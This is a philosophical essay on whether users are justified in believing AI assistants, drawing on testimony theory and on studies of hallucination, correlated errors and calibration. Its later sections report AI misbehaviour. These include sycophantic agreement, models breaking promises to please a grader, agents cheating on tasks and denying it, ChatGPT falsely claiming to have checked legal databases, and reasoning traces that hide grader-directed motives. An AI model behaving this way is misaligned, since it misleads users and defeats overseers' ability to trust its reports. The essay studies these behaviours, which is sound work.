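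Graham (2005), in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, separates the complaint that some people lack the evidence reductionism requires from the complaint that it demands too much thought even from people who have that evidence. The traveller doesn't work through an argument about passers-by before she sets off. Robert Audi's position suggests an answer to the second complaint. He thinks people form beliefs based on what others say without inference, but that their other beliefs justify them. The traveller therefore needs to have the materials for an argument, but doesn't need to use them. This answers the complaint about thought but not the one about evidence, because someone who lacks the materials still has nothing to justify the belief.

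### Reid and Burge on believing by default

Thomas Reid argued in 1764, against Hume, that people trust others naturally and learn from experience to trust less. He wrote that trust is "strongest in childhood, and limited and restrained by experience", whereas it would grow with reasoning and experience if it came from them. He held that people by nature tend to speak the truth (the principle of veracity) and to believe what others tell them (the principle of credulity). He compared a child who relies on other people's reason to an infant who is carried before she can walk. A child who waited for proof of each speaker's honesty would believe almost nothing and could not be taught.

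Reid's observation shows that children do trust, and that they would be badly off if they didn't, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are justified. Non-reductionists usually argue for that by comparing testimony with perception. A person may believe that there is a chair in the room without first proving that her eyes are reliable, and if nature has also equipped people to learn from each other, it seems arbitrary to demand proof that a speaker is reliable. Reid himself noticed a limit to the comparison, since a hearer relies on another person's authority, whereas someone who believes her own senses does not.

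The most influential modern defence of the default is Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993). His Acceptance Principle allows a person to accept whatever someone presents to her as true, as long as she can understand it and has no stronger reasons against it. Burge calls this permission an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that an entitlement, unlike what Burge calls a justification, does not consist in having reasons. A child who believes what she sees is entitled to her belief even though she couldn't defend it and has no idea that it needs defending. Burge did not think the default settles many adult decisions. He wondered, with some exaggeration, whether it could ever be decisive for anyone over eleven, and described it as a starting point for reason.

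Critics object that the principle licenses gullibility. A reader who comes across an anonymous blog, for example, may have no reason either to doubt or to believe what it says, and Fricker thinks believing it would be irresponsible. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that a non-reductionist can require hearers to stay alert for defeaters, so someone who would have missed an obvious warning sign is not entitled to believe by default. Fricker has answered them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be mainly about the label "non-reductionist". But the two positions still differ on whether a hearer who has been alert and noticed nothing either way may believe the speaker. Goldberg and Henderson's position allows it and Fricker's does not. A careful first-time user of an AI assistant may well be such a hearer.

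Graham's 2005 paper offers another way to weaken the objection. He distinguishes having some justification for a belief from having enough to be justified on balance. The version of the default he defends claims only that understanding a speaker's statement gives the hearer some justification for believing it, which may not be enough. The blog post then deserves a little credence, which sounds less gullible. Likewise, a patient could have some justification for believing that two medicines are safe together, but not enough on balance.

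Paul Faulkner gives a different reason for being stricter about testimony than about perception, which is that people can lie and tables and chairs can't. Christopher Green replies that perception is open to deceit too, since people make fake objects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a testifier could in principle be a reliable robot with no freedom to deceive anyone. If Faulkner's worry were the only ground for caution, such a robot would deserve more trust than a person. But a source that never lies can still be wrong, and an assistant that mixes up two product names misleads its user as badly as a liar would.

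### Lackey's hybrid

Jennifer Lackey thinks that a hearer's justification has two conditions and that each side has overlooked one of them. The speaker must actually be reliable, whether or not the hearer can tell, and the hearer must have some positive reason to rely on the speaker that doesn't rest wholly on testimony. Because justification also depends on the speaker's reliability, the hearer's reason can be much weaker than reductionists require. It need only be good enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. The traveller's rough idea of how people behave when someone asks the way may be enough, provided that the passer-by does know where the hotel is. Even a young child might have a reason this modest.

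A drawback of the view is that the driver who hears from Rebecca and Umar is justified in believing only Rebecca, because only she is reliable, even though he has the same modest reason to believe each of them. Lackey's requirement of a positive reason softens this result but doesn't remove it, because a hearer can do everything that is up to her and still lack justification. The requirement is also vague, since people can disagree about how little evidence makes reliance "not irrational". It would be reasonable to require more evidence before swallowing tablets than before walking three blocks, but justifying that difference takes a further principle about what is at stake.

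### Burge's argument applied to an assistant

Burge's defence of the default is the natural place to look for one that covers machines, because he does not base it on facts about human beings. In outline, and leaving out refinements that Graham discusses, the argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, meaning one that forms beliefs and acts for reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because it has mostly true beliefs and, other things being equal, says what it believes.
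3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth.
4. So a person who understands a message may accept it, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

Each sign can sometimes mislead. None of the steps requires the source to be human, and Graham points out that a Martian or an intelligent blob would do equally well. Being artificial therefore does not by itself disqualify an assistant.

For an assistant, the doubtful step is the first, from intelligible speech to a rational source. Burge supports it by arguing that a being can express propositions only if it belongs to a system of perceiving, believing and acting in the world. Language models produce intelligible sentences, but philosophers dispute whether they believe anything. If they don't, they are intelligible sources that aren't rational, which Burge thought we could presume we weren't dealing with. Intelligibility would still be a sign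 of a rational source in general, as smoke is a sign of fire even though theatres have smoke machines. But a reader who knows that such a model wrote a sentence can't treat its intelligibility as that sign, just as a spectator who knows that a machine made the smoke can't treat it as a sign of fire.

*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates two default entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on one's understanding of a message and the other to rely on the rationality of its source. The woman with the two medicines keeps the first, since she has no reason to think she has misread the reply. The second is in question because of what she knows about where the reply came from.

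Burge could respond by appealing to normal conditions. As Graham explains Burge's theory, people are entitled to rely on an ability if it is working properly and is reliable in the conditions that shaped it. For understanding language, these are the conditions in which the human language faculty evolved and in which the person learned to talk. People keep the entitlement outside those conditions if they have no reason to think they have left them. People whom a website has tricked into thinking they are chatting with a human pharmacist could therefore be entitled to believe a chatbot. The woman, however, knows that she is using an AI system. Today's adults did not learn to talk from such systems, so she has at least some reason to think that her conditions are not normal in Burge's sense. Perhaps children who learn to talk partly from assistants will be in a different position, provided that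 those assistants are reliable.

The second step is controversial even for human speakers, because lying can be rational. Burge answers that reason has the function of presenting truth to others, whatever the speaker's own interests. A liar may be doing what is best for herself, but her reason is failing in one of its functions, and hearers may presume that a speaker's reason isn't failing in this way unless they have grounds for suspicion. Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but finds three gaps in this defence of it.

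Graham argues that having a function doesn't make a thing reliable. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, but it may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. Much of what people say also depends on what they have seen or heard, and Burge himself came to deny that perception is necessarily reliable, even in normal conditions. Finally, Graham distinguishes giving the reasoner true beliefs from giving them to other people. Someone who believes what suits her against the evidence is irrational in one respect. But speaking is an action, and a person who lies for a good reason may be no more irrational than one who takes a nap because she wants rest more than a walk.

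Graham defended the default as a necessary truth in 2005 but later came to doubt it. If he is right to doubt it, the reliability of human speakers depends on contingent facts about human beings and their societies. We could not then extend the default to assistants just because their sentences make sense. We would need evidence about how assistants produce their answers and how often those answers are true.

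### Burge on computer proof

Burge discussed reliance on a machine directly in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). His example was the four-colour theorem, according to which any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which was more than any person could do by hand. Thomas Tymoczko regarded the computer as a piece of laboratory equipment and concluded that mathematicians believe the theorem partly on empirical grounds, because they have to assume that carefully written programs are reliable.

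Burge compared it with memory instead. A mathematician partway through a long proof may recall that she proved a lemma yesterday. She doesn't have to test her memory before using the lemma, because reasoning depends on memory, and she may rely on it unless something seems wrong. Burge held that a mathematician may rely on the computer's printout in a similar way, without independent evidence that the machine is reliable.

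Burge's argument doesn't extend to an AI assistant without a further premise, though it seems to supply the default that a first-time user needs. It relies on a comparison with Appel and Haken's program, which carried out steps that they had specified and could in principle have performed themselves, and so continued their reasoning much as memory does. An assistant answering a question about cough medicine doesn't follow a procedure that its developers wrote down, or that its user would recognise as her own way of answering the question. Nobody can tell why it gave a particular reply by reading the trained model's internal numbers.

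Mathematics can be an exception. If an assistant writes a proof in a formal language, an ordinary program whose rules people understand can check every line. Relying on this checker is much like relying on Appel and Haken's program. Questions about medicines have no formal proofs to check. A program can look up two drugs in a database of interactions, but the entries are the testimony of the people who compiled it.

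Burge originally thought that a hearer could sometimes have a warrant from testimony that did not depend on the senses at all, as Graham (2018) recounts in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*. By 2011 he had concluded that this was a mistake, because a hearer always depends partly on perceiving the words. This changed his view of the kind of support a hearer has, but he kept the Acceptance Principle and still thought that she needs no argument for the speaker's reliability.

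Burge did not think the default was enough for knowledge, even where it applies. The hearer's own entitlement makes her belief reasonable, but whether she knows also depends on the warrant that people earlier in the chain have. This would explain why Wilma doesn't know where Barney has been when Fred invents a story that happens to be true.

### Natural function and training

Reid's version of the default fits Graham's point about contingent facts better. Reid thought hearers could rely on credulity because nature had paired it with veracity. Graham uses a related idea, that of function. On the account he uses, a thing has the function of producing an effect if producing that effect explains why the thing is there. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. The ability to understand other people's statements may likewise have the function of giving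 hearers true beliefs.

Assistants have no evolutionary history, but their training resembles natural selection in that it strengthens whatever patterns lead to highly graded answers. Developers try to make assistants helpful and honest, and where an assistant tends to give true answers, it does so because true answers were graded highly. It therefore makes some sense to say that this tendency has a function in Graham's sense.

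Graders can't always recognise a true answer, so it is hard to tell whether their grades selected for truth or for seeming true. With simple arithmetic or well-known facts about common painkillers, an answer's truth helps to explain its grade. On harder subjects, its seeming true may explain the grade equally well. Training for helpfulness can even work against truth, since a user who wants a plain yes may be happier with one than with an accurate account of mixed evidence. An assistant may therefore have a counterpart to Reid's veracity on some subjects but not on others, with nothing in its wording to show which.

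Graham's warning about functions also applies here. He points out that a professional baseball player who gets a hit in 35% of his attempts is among the best in the game, but he is effective rather than reliable, so it would be a mistake to bet on his next attempt. Similarly, a company can have good reason to release an assistant that does better than its rivals on hard medical questions, even if it gets many of them wrong.

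Of Reid's two principles, veracity and credulity, credulity needs no counterpart in an AI assistant, because people tend to believe what they are told whatever the source. Those who grew up among speakers who tend to tell the truth are just as ready to believe an assistant. Before claiming that this readiness is appropriate, a non-reductionist who follows Reid would have to show that training has given assistants a substitute for veracity. The user herself would not have to show this. If people are justified by default in believing assistants, she is justified even if she has never thought about training.

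### The alien diary

Lackey's best-known argument against trusting speakers by default uses an example in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook containing what appears to be a diary in English. The diary reports that tigers have eaten some of the writer's friends. The reader has no defeater, because she knows nothing about these beings that counts against the report. But she also has nothing to support it, such as evidence that the words mean what they would mean on Earth or that the writer isn't being ironic. Lackey concludes that she would not be justified in believing the report, and that a hearer therefore needs some positive reason to trust a speaker.

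Some non-reductionists disagree about the case, and think excessive suspicion is as much a fault as gullibility. Green argues that a parallel case would raise the same problem for perception. Someone suddenly finds herself in strange surroundings and seems to see ordinary objects through a window, though for all she knows it is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green's point is that if she may believe her eyes without first ruling this out, the reader may believe the diary. The parallel is a good one, but it can also support the opposite conclusion, because a person who has no idea where she is might be wise to doubt that she is looking through a window.

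Like the diary, an assistant's reply is readable text from an unfamiliar kind of source, but its reader can take more for granted. Developers train language models on human writing, so the models' English words mean what they appear to mean. The reply also answers a question the woman has just asked, and she can ask the assistant to explain it. Most of Lackey's doubts about meaning and irony therefore don't apply.

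The remaining doubt is about how texts from such a source relate to the facts. People know a good deal about this when the author is human. Someone who gives an exact dose has usually looked it up or learned it, and someone who is guessing often says so. A language model can produce an exact figure in either case. Unlike the diary, which at least looks strange, the model's reply reads so much like a person's that a new user may apply what she knows about people without noticing.

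Hardly anyone who uses an assistant today knows as little about it as the diary's reader knows about the diary. Most users will have heard from friends or the news that such systems are often useful and sometimes wrong. This is itself testimony, but it can still supply the kind of reason Lackey wants, as long as users' confidence in their friends rests partly on their own experience of them. However, hearing that assistants are often useful gives little reason to trust one about drug interactions. The diary case makes it hard to defend a default of trusting every intelligible text whatever its source, but it leaves room for a default of trusting only the kinds of source that are in fact suitable.

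Graham's 2005 formulation of the default extends it to "seeming" speakers, so a hearer who mistakes a noise for a statement still gets some justification. It isn't obvious whether an assistant counts as a seeming speaker for a user who knows what it is. A stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, but they no longer have good reason to think it bent. If an assistant only seems to be a speaker, as the stick only seems bent, then a user who understands this can't rely on the default alone and needs some other reason to think the answers are true.

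### Reliability that the user has never checked

The user may need no such reason, as long as the assistant is in fact a good source. Externalists hold that what justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's awareness, while internalists require the believer to have access to it. The best-known externalist theory is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. His examples of such processes include perception, memory and good reasoning. If reliabilism is right, a first-time user who believes an accurate assistant may be justified in the same way as a child who believes what she sees.

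Goldberg describes how a person can inherit this kind of support from arrangements other people have made. In what he calls epistemically engineered environments, social practices and norms entitle people to expect that the instruments they use are in good order. Someone who buys a kitchen thermometer doesn't test it against another. Manufacturers calibrate thermometers, shops send back faulty ones, and customers complain about any that get through. Because others do this work and the buyer is entitled to expect it of them, she can form justified beliefs about the temperature of her roast without checking the thermometer herself.

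The medicine leaflet is part of an environment like this, since a regulator has to approve the manufacturer's wording. An assistant fits the description less well. Developers test their systems and correct some of the faults that users report, but they can't check each answer in advance, and a system that does well in general tests may still fail on a particular combination of medicines. Goldberg's account also depends on what users may legitimately expect, and a company that tells its customers to check important answers implies that checking is partly their job. An assistant built for pharmacists, with a controlled set of sources and people who review its errors, would be much more like the thermometer.

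Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge but fail internalist ones. On the internalist standard, a belief is knowledge only if the believer can give reasons for it as premises. Hila gives the example of transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to describe the sizes of infinite collections. A person can accept on authority that these numbers exist, but in Hila's view only someone who understands the proof can justify the claim herself. According to Hila, a chatbot has no access to the grounds for its information, and at best it reliably passes on what people have already justified.

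This claim is mainly about the chatbot, and the user's justification is a separate matter. A printed encyclopedia can't reflect on its grounds either, but its readers may have excellent reasons to think it accurate. Hila allows for this kind of dependence. Commuters who cross a bridge rely on engineering standards they couldn't apply themselves, and no one could justify more than a fraction of their beliefs unaided. In return, Hila asks people to apply strict standards in their own fields and to keep evaluating the sources they depend on elsewhere. A first-time user who has given no thought to the assistant's reliability doesn't meet this requirement, even if the assistant's answer is correct.

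The reliabilist half of Hila's claim needs qualifying too. Hila acknowledges that language models still make up plausible falsehoods, cites arguments that this can't be wholly eliminated, and says that a model is only as good as its data. Graham, in discussing Burge, uses Goldman's distinction between conditional and unconditional reliability. Memory is conditionally reliable because it gives back true beliefs if true beliefs went in. A system that only passed on what people had established would be reliable in the same way. But an assistant that combines true statements about two cough medicines into a false one about the woman's medicine fails even this test. Whether such failures are rare enough depends on the kind of question, so a reliabilist can't give one verdict on "believing assistants".

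Internalists and externalists disagree most sharply about users who can't tell good assistants from bad ones. If two such users get the same answer from different assistants, only one of which is reliable, they are in much the same position as the driver who hears from Rebecca and Umar. A reliabilist says that only the reliable assistant's user is justified, while an internalist says that both are or neither is. The reliabilist's verdict is useful to anyone deciding which assistants to build or recommend, but less useful to the two users, who would need evidence about reliability to apply it to themselves.

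The table compares the verdicts on three people who believe an assistant's answer about two common medicines without checking it. The first-time user knows nothing in particular about the assistant. The experienced user has checked many of its earlier answers to similar questions and found them correct. The warned user has the same experience but has just learned from a good source that the assistant often confuses medicines with similar names. This warning is more serious than a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes, since every source can.

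| View | First-time user | Experienced user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fricker's local reductionism | Not justified, for lack of evidence about this source | Justified, if she also stays alert for signs of error | Not justified, unless her experience answers the warning |
| Non-reductionism, if the default covers assistants | Justified by default | Justified | Not justified until she has dealt with the warning |
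| Non-reductionism, if the default covers only rational speakers | Not justified by default, so she needs other reasons | Justified by her experience | Not justified, unless her experience answers the warning |
| Lackey's hybrid | Not justified without some positive reason, even if the assistant is reliable | Justified, if the assistant is in fact reliable | Not justified while the warning stands |
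| Reliabilism | Justified, if the assistant is reliable on such questions | Justified, on the same condition | Not justified on versions that let defeaters count; otherwise as for the first-time user |
| Hila's standard for relying on sources | Not met, because she has not evaluated the source | Met, if she keeps evaluating it | Not met until she has taken the warning into account |

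## What reasons a user can have to believe an assistant

Local reductionists require a user to have evidence about the particular assistant she uses, and Lackey requires at least a modest positive reason. Even a user entitled to believe an assistant by default needs reasons once she has a defeater to answer. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) looks for such reasons among the methods people already use to judge what they read online. He has no general objection to believing machines, and he believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. He asks whether he could believe a chatbot even that much without confirming its answer elsewhere.

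Magnus thinks no single reliability figure could give users a reason to believe chatbots. A figure for ChatGPT would not apply to Gemini. Engineers also keep changing each system, and a chatbot that stops giving a notorious wrong answer may have improved in general or may just have had that answer patched. Its accuracy also varies with the topic and the wording of the question. He therefore considers five methods readers can use to assess a source themselves: checking its authority, its style, the plausibility of its claims, its answers on matters they already know about, and whether other sources agree with it. He argues that all five work badly for chatbots, although he allows that other methods, or several in combination, might work better.

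Magnus's examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT usually answered from its training alone. Assistants in late 2026 can search the web, cite pages and run programs, which weakens some of his arguments but not others.

### Authority

People believe an established source more readily than a shady one. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has a model of discourse but no separate model of the world the discourse is about. He imagines a language model trained on records of chess games and everything people write about chess. It might play a decent game, but it would sometimes make an illegal move, or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move. He acknowledges that researchers found an internal representation of the board in a model trained only on Othello games, but replies that a chatbot's training text also includes discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*,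 and that any of that text might affect the next move.

Magnus finds the same weakness in quotations. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Magnus points out that the proper way to quote a source is to look it up with ordinary database operations. Many current assistants can do this, and can pass a chess position to a chess program. His argument still applies to answers based on training alone, but it is much weaker against answers that repeat a database entry the assistant has just retrieved.

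Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that search and other tools make a model "more convincing rather than more knowing". They describe text generation as a walk from one likely word fragment to the next, in which nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones. But they accept that external mechanisms can constrain the output, and looking up a drug interaction is one of these. The woman with the two medicines doesn't need to decide whether the model knows anything, as long as its sentence matches the entry.

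An assistant sometimes links to a page that doesn't support what it said. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a serious problem with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31%. The answers date from 2025, and news is a hard test because the facts keep changing, so these figures aren't estimates for today's assistants on other subjects.

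If the woman follows the link to the manufacturer's leaflet, she can judge the leaflet by its authority in the usual way and no longer needs the assistant to be an authority. Magnus asks why someone who plans to consult traditional sources anyway would bother with a chatbot. One reason is that finding the right paragraph can take much longer than reading it.

### Style, plausibility and declining to answer

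A reader may reasonably think that someone who writes like a physicist knows some physics. Magnus explains this with a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between being able to talk like an expert and being able to contribute to the field. Among people, the two abilities tend to go together, because someone who learns the language of a subject usually picks up some of its content. Language models can talk like experts without that knowledge, even when they have access to search, so an assistant's fluency is no reason to believe it, however much it sways readers.

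Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible. Magnus questioned ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers use, all of them his own. In one exchange, it attributed the name to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows nothing about the thesis can see that this is wrong, because the name includes Rudner and Douglas, not Popper and Lewis. Magnus accepts using plausibility to reject plainly absurd claims, but not to believe claims that sound right. Believing what sounds right works with a person who sincerely asserts something and would have said if she were guessing. He argues that a chatbot doesn't distinguish assertion from conjecture, and that how confident or hesitant it sounds has no connection with whether the claim is true.

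Rejecting absurdities probably helps less as assistants improve, since fewer of their mistakes are blatant. "These medicines do not interact" sounds plausible whether it is true or false. But Magnus's objection to the positive use no longer fits every model, because some have become much better at declining to answer when they don't know.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields that include health and law. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Because Argon seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, the fact that it gives a definite answer is some evidence that the answer is correct.

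Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the test, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, is 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, and a user who believed all its definite answers would be wrong about one time in four. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. On the same assumption, it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, so about one in fourteen of its definite answers is wrong. A user who intends to check everything may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets more answers right, but one who won't check is better off with Carbon.

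These models do far better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that even the best models answered its hard questions correctly only slightly more often than incorrectly. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy. The questions are difficult by design and test what a model recalls, whereas an assistant may look up the woman's medicines before it answers, so she shouldn't conclude that one answer in four about common medicines is wrong.

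It would be even more useful if assistants could say how sure they are. A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are true. If an assistant were well calibrated, the woman could believe its confident answers and check the rest. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models tend to be overconfident, but the studies they cite for this date from 2020 to 2023. The large differences in hallucination rate suggest that calibration now varies a lot between models, though declining to answer is a much cruder signal than a stated probability.

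### Track records

Readers often test a source on things they already know and, if it does well, believe it on things they don't. Magnus calls this "calibration", which here does not mean the match between confidence and accuracy. This test works for an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does.

ChatGPT failed this test. When Magnus asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information. The thesis is related to a much better-known argument about inductive risk, that scientists should consider the harm a mistake would do before they accept a hypothesis. When Magnus asked about inductive risk first, he could get a fairly good answer, but when he then asked how the thesis was related to it, he got several paragraphs that were often terrible. Someone who knew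 about inductive risk would have found the first answer good and been misled by the second. A current assistant could search for Magnus's papers, and a model that declines when it lacks an answer would be less likely to invent one. Even so, a good answer on one topic is weak evidence that the answer on the next will be good.

A long record on one kind of question is better evidence. Suppose a source gets a proportion *e* of its answers wrong, and a user checks *n* of them. The probability that all *n* are right is

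(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *e* is 1%, this probability falls just below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So after about 300 checked answers without an error, a user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, in the sense that such a clean record would be unlikely if the rate were 1% or more. A user who finds one error needs about 470 checked answers for the same confidence. The woman has compared some of the assistant's answers with her pharmacist's over two years. If she checked 50 and all were correct, she can rule out only an error rate above about 6%.

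Even this calculation assumes that her past questions are a fair sample of the ones she will ask. She would learn little about rare combinations from three hundred correct answers about common painkillers. The calculation also assumes that her pharmacist was right and that the system has stayed the same. Magnus's complaint that chatbots are moving targets still applies, since after a major update the old record is evidence about a somewhat different system. The update may well have improved it, but she can't learn that from answers she checked beforehand.

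### Asking a second assistant

If one assistant's track record is too short to rely on, a user might believe only what several sources agree on, a method Magnus calls sampling. He thinks asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking one. How much it helps to ask different chatbots depends on how often they make mistakes on the same questions.

If two models each answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions and both are right on 90.25%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, so when the models agree, they are both wrong in 0.25 out of every 90.5 cases, or about 0.3% of the time. That would make a second opinion very valuable.

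If the errors correlate, the probability that both models are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each model's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors on exactly the same questions. With *p* at 0.05 and *ρ* at 0.6, both models are wrong on 3.1% of questions and both are right on 93.1%. When they agree, they are wrong about 3% of the time. The user has cut her risk from 5% to about 3% by asking twice, and someone who assumed independence would think it ten times lower than it is.

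Models from different companies can be expected to make similar mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text and their search tools may retrieve the same pages. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure differs from *ρ*, which also depends on how often both models are wrong, but it is still strong evidence against independence. The researchers also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them, so choosing the two best assistants may not help much.

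When two assistants give the same answer to an open question, such as a maximum dose in milligrams, their agreement would mean more if they made mistakes independently, because with many possible wrong answers, independent mistakes would rarely match. The 60% figure shows that it is risky to assume this independence. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one assistant answers yes and the other no, one of them is wrong, and the woman has good reason to call the pharmacist.

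### Sycophancy

Magnus argues that sincerity, which philosophers usually require of a trustworthy speaker, doesn't apply to chatbots, because they don't have beliefs in the usual sense. But a user still needs to know whether something other than the facts, such as her own opinion, is shaping the answer. The tendency of language models to agree with users when they shouldn't is called sycophancy.

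*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements drawn from multiple-choice exam questions, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers either asked directly whether a statement was true or mentioned it in passing, posing as a student who wanted search terms for an exam or a professor who wanted relevant papers. When the statement was mentioned in passing, the models objected to it in only 65.3% of their answers. Most models objected less often than when asked directly, so they failed to use knowledge they could show in response to a direct question. The models also objected less often when a statement supposedly came from a textbook than when it supposedly came from a friend.

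Many of the objections were easy to miss. Of the answers to indirect requests, 29.4% mixed objection with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its answers. In a further experiment with 300 people, such ambiguous answers sometimes failed to correct a false belief. Five of the seven models were open-weight, several of them small, and none of the seven was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may be too high for current assistants. The difference between direct and indirect requests is more useful to users than the exact rates. The woman would do better to ask whether her medicines interact than to ask for something to read about why they don't.

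A model can also give in when a user keeps repeating a mistaken view. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had one language model play a stubborn user and argue with another for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested, four of them production systems, gave in more often as the conversation grew longer, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in. So if an assistant comes to agree with a user after a long argument, its agreement gives her little new reason to hold her view.

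### Pleasing the grader and cheating

A model trained on graded answers might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other on documents describing the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

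A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader, most likely because of the training in between. Other tests in the study, mostly on coding style, showed a similar trend, though its strength varied.

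OpenAI does not offer these versions to the public, and safety training might have changed the result. The researchers doubt that standard methods would always be enough, because a model that gives whatever answers the grader rewards can score as well as one with the right aims. They also warn that if the grader is flawed, such a model will give answers that look correct over ones that are. This would matter most on questions where graders can't recognise a true answer.

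Tests show that some current models cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same test, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

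A model that cheats may also deny it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules prohibit. Its researchers treat their rates as lower bounds because their automated monitor may miss some cheating. METR, an evaluation organisation, catalogues cases from tests and real use in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 involved both overstepping its task and some form of deception. Because the catalogue includes only known cases, it can't show how common such behaviour is.

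These results are only indirect evidence about the woman's answer. An agent cheats when it can appear to complete a task without completing it, and a short factual question offers less scope for that. The results matter more if she asks the assistant to do work before it answers, such as reading six studies and comparing their findings. An agent that takes shortcuts might read only two and describe all six. If she then asks whether it read them all, a "yes" is weak evidence, as it was for the lawyers in 2023. A record of the pages the agent opened, kept by ordinary software, would be much better evidence.

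### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants produce a reasoning trace, a passage of working that comes before the answer, and some show it to users in full or in summary. Marchal and colleagues warn that these traces are often brittle and may be rationalisations after the fact, so a user may not be able to learn from them how the assistant reached its answer.

The tests of o3 support this warning. In one set, versions of the model mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So at least some of those actions came without any mention of the grader, and a person reading only the trace would have missed the motive. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues based their main measure on how behaviour changes when a model's beliefs change.

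A trace can still be good evidence against an answer. Huang found that when models gave in to a mistaken user, their traces often contained the correct position. A user who saw it there would have a strong reason to distrust the final reply. The finding rules out simple ignorance, because the correct position was available to the model, but it doesn't show how the model came to give a different answer. Huang's interpretation that the model "chooses to please a user" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

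A user can also judge displayed reasoning by its steps, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. If the trace contains a calculation, she can check for herself whether the steps lead to the conclusion. This works for a sum or a short deduction, but it works badly for the woman, because the trace in her case would mostly consist of further claims about pharmacology that she can't assess.

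### When checking is worth the cost

Since none of these reasons is conclusive, she may want to check some answers, and a simple calculation helps to decide which. Let *r* be the assistant's reliability on this kind of question, *c* the chance that a check would catch an error, and *L* the loss that she would suffer from acting on a wrong answer. The check is worth making if it costs less than

(1 − *r*) × *c* × *L*.

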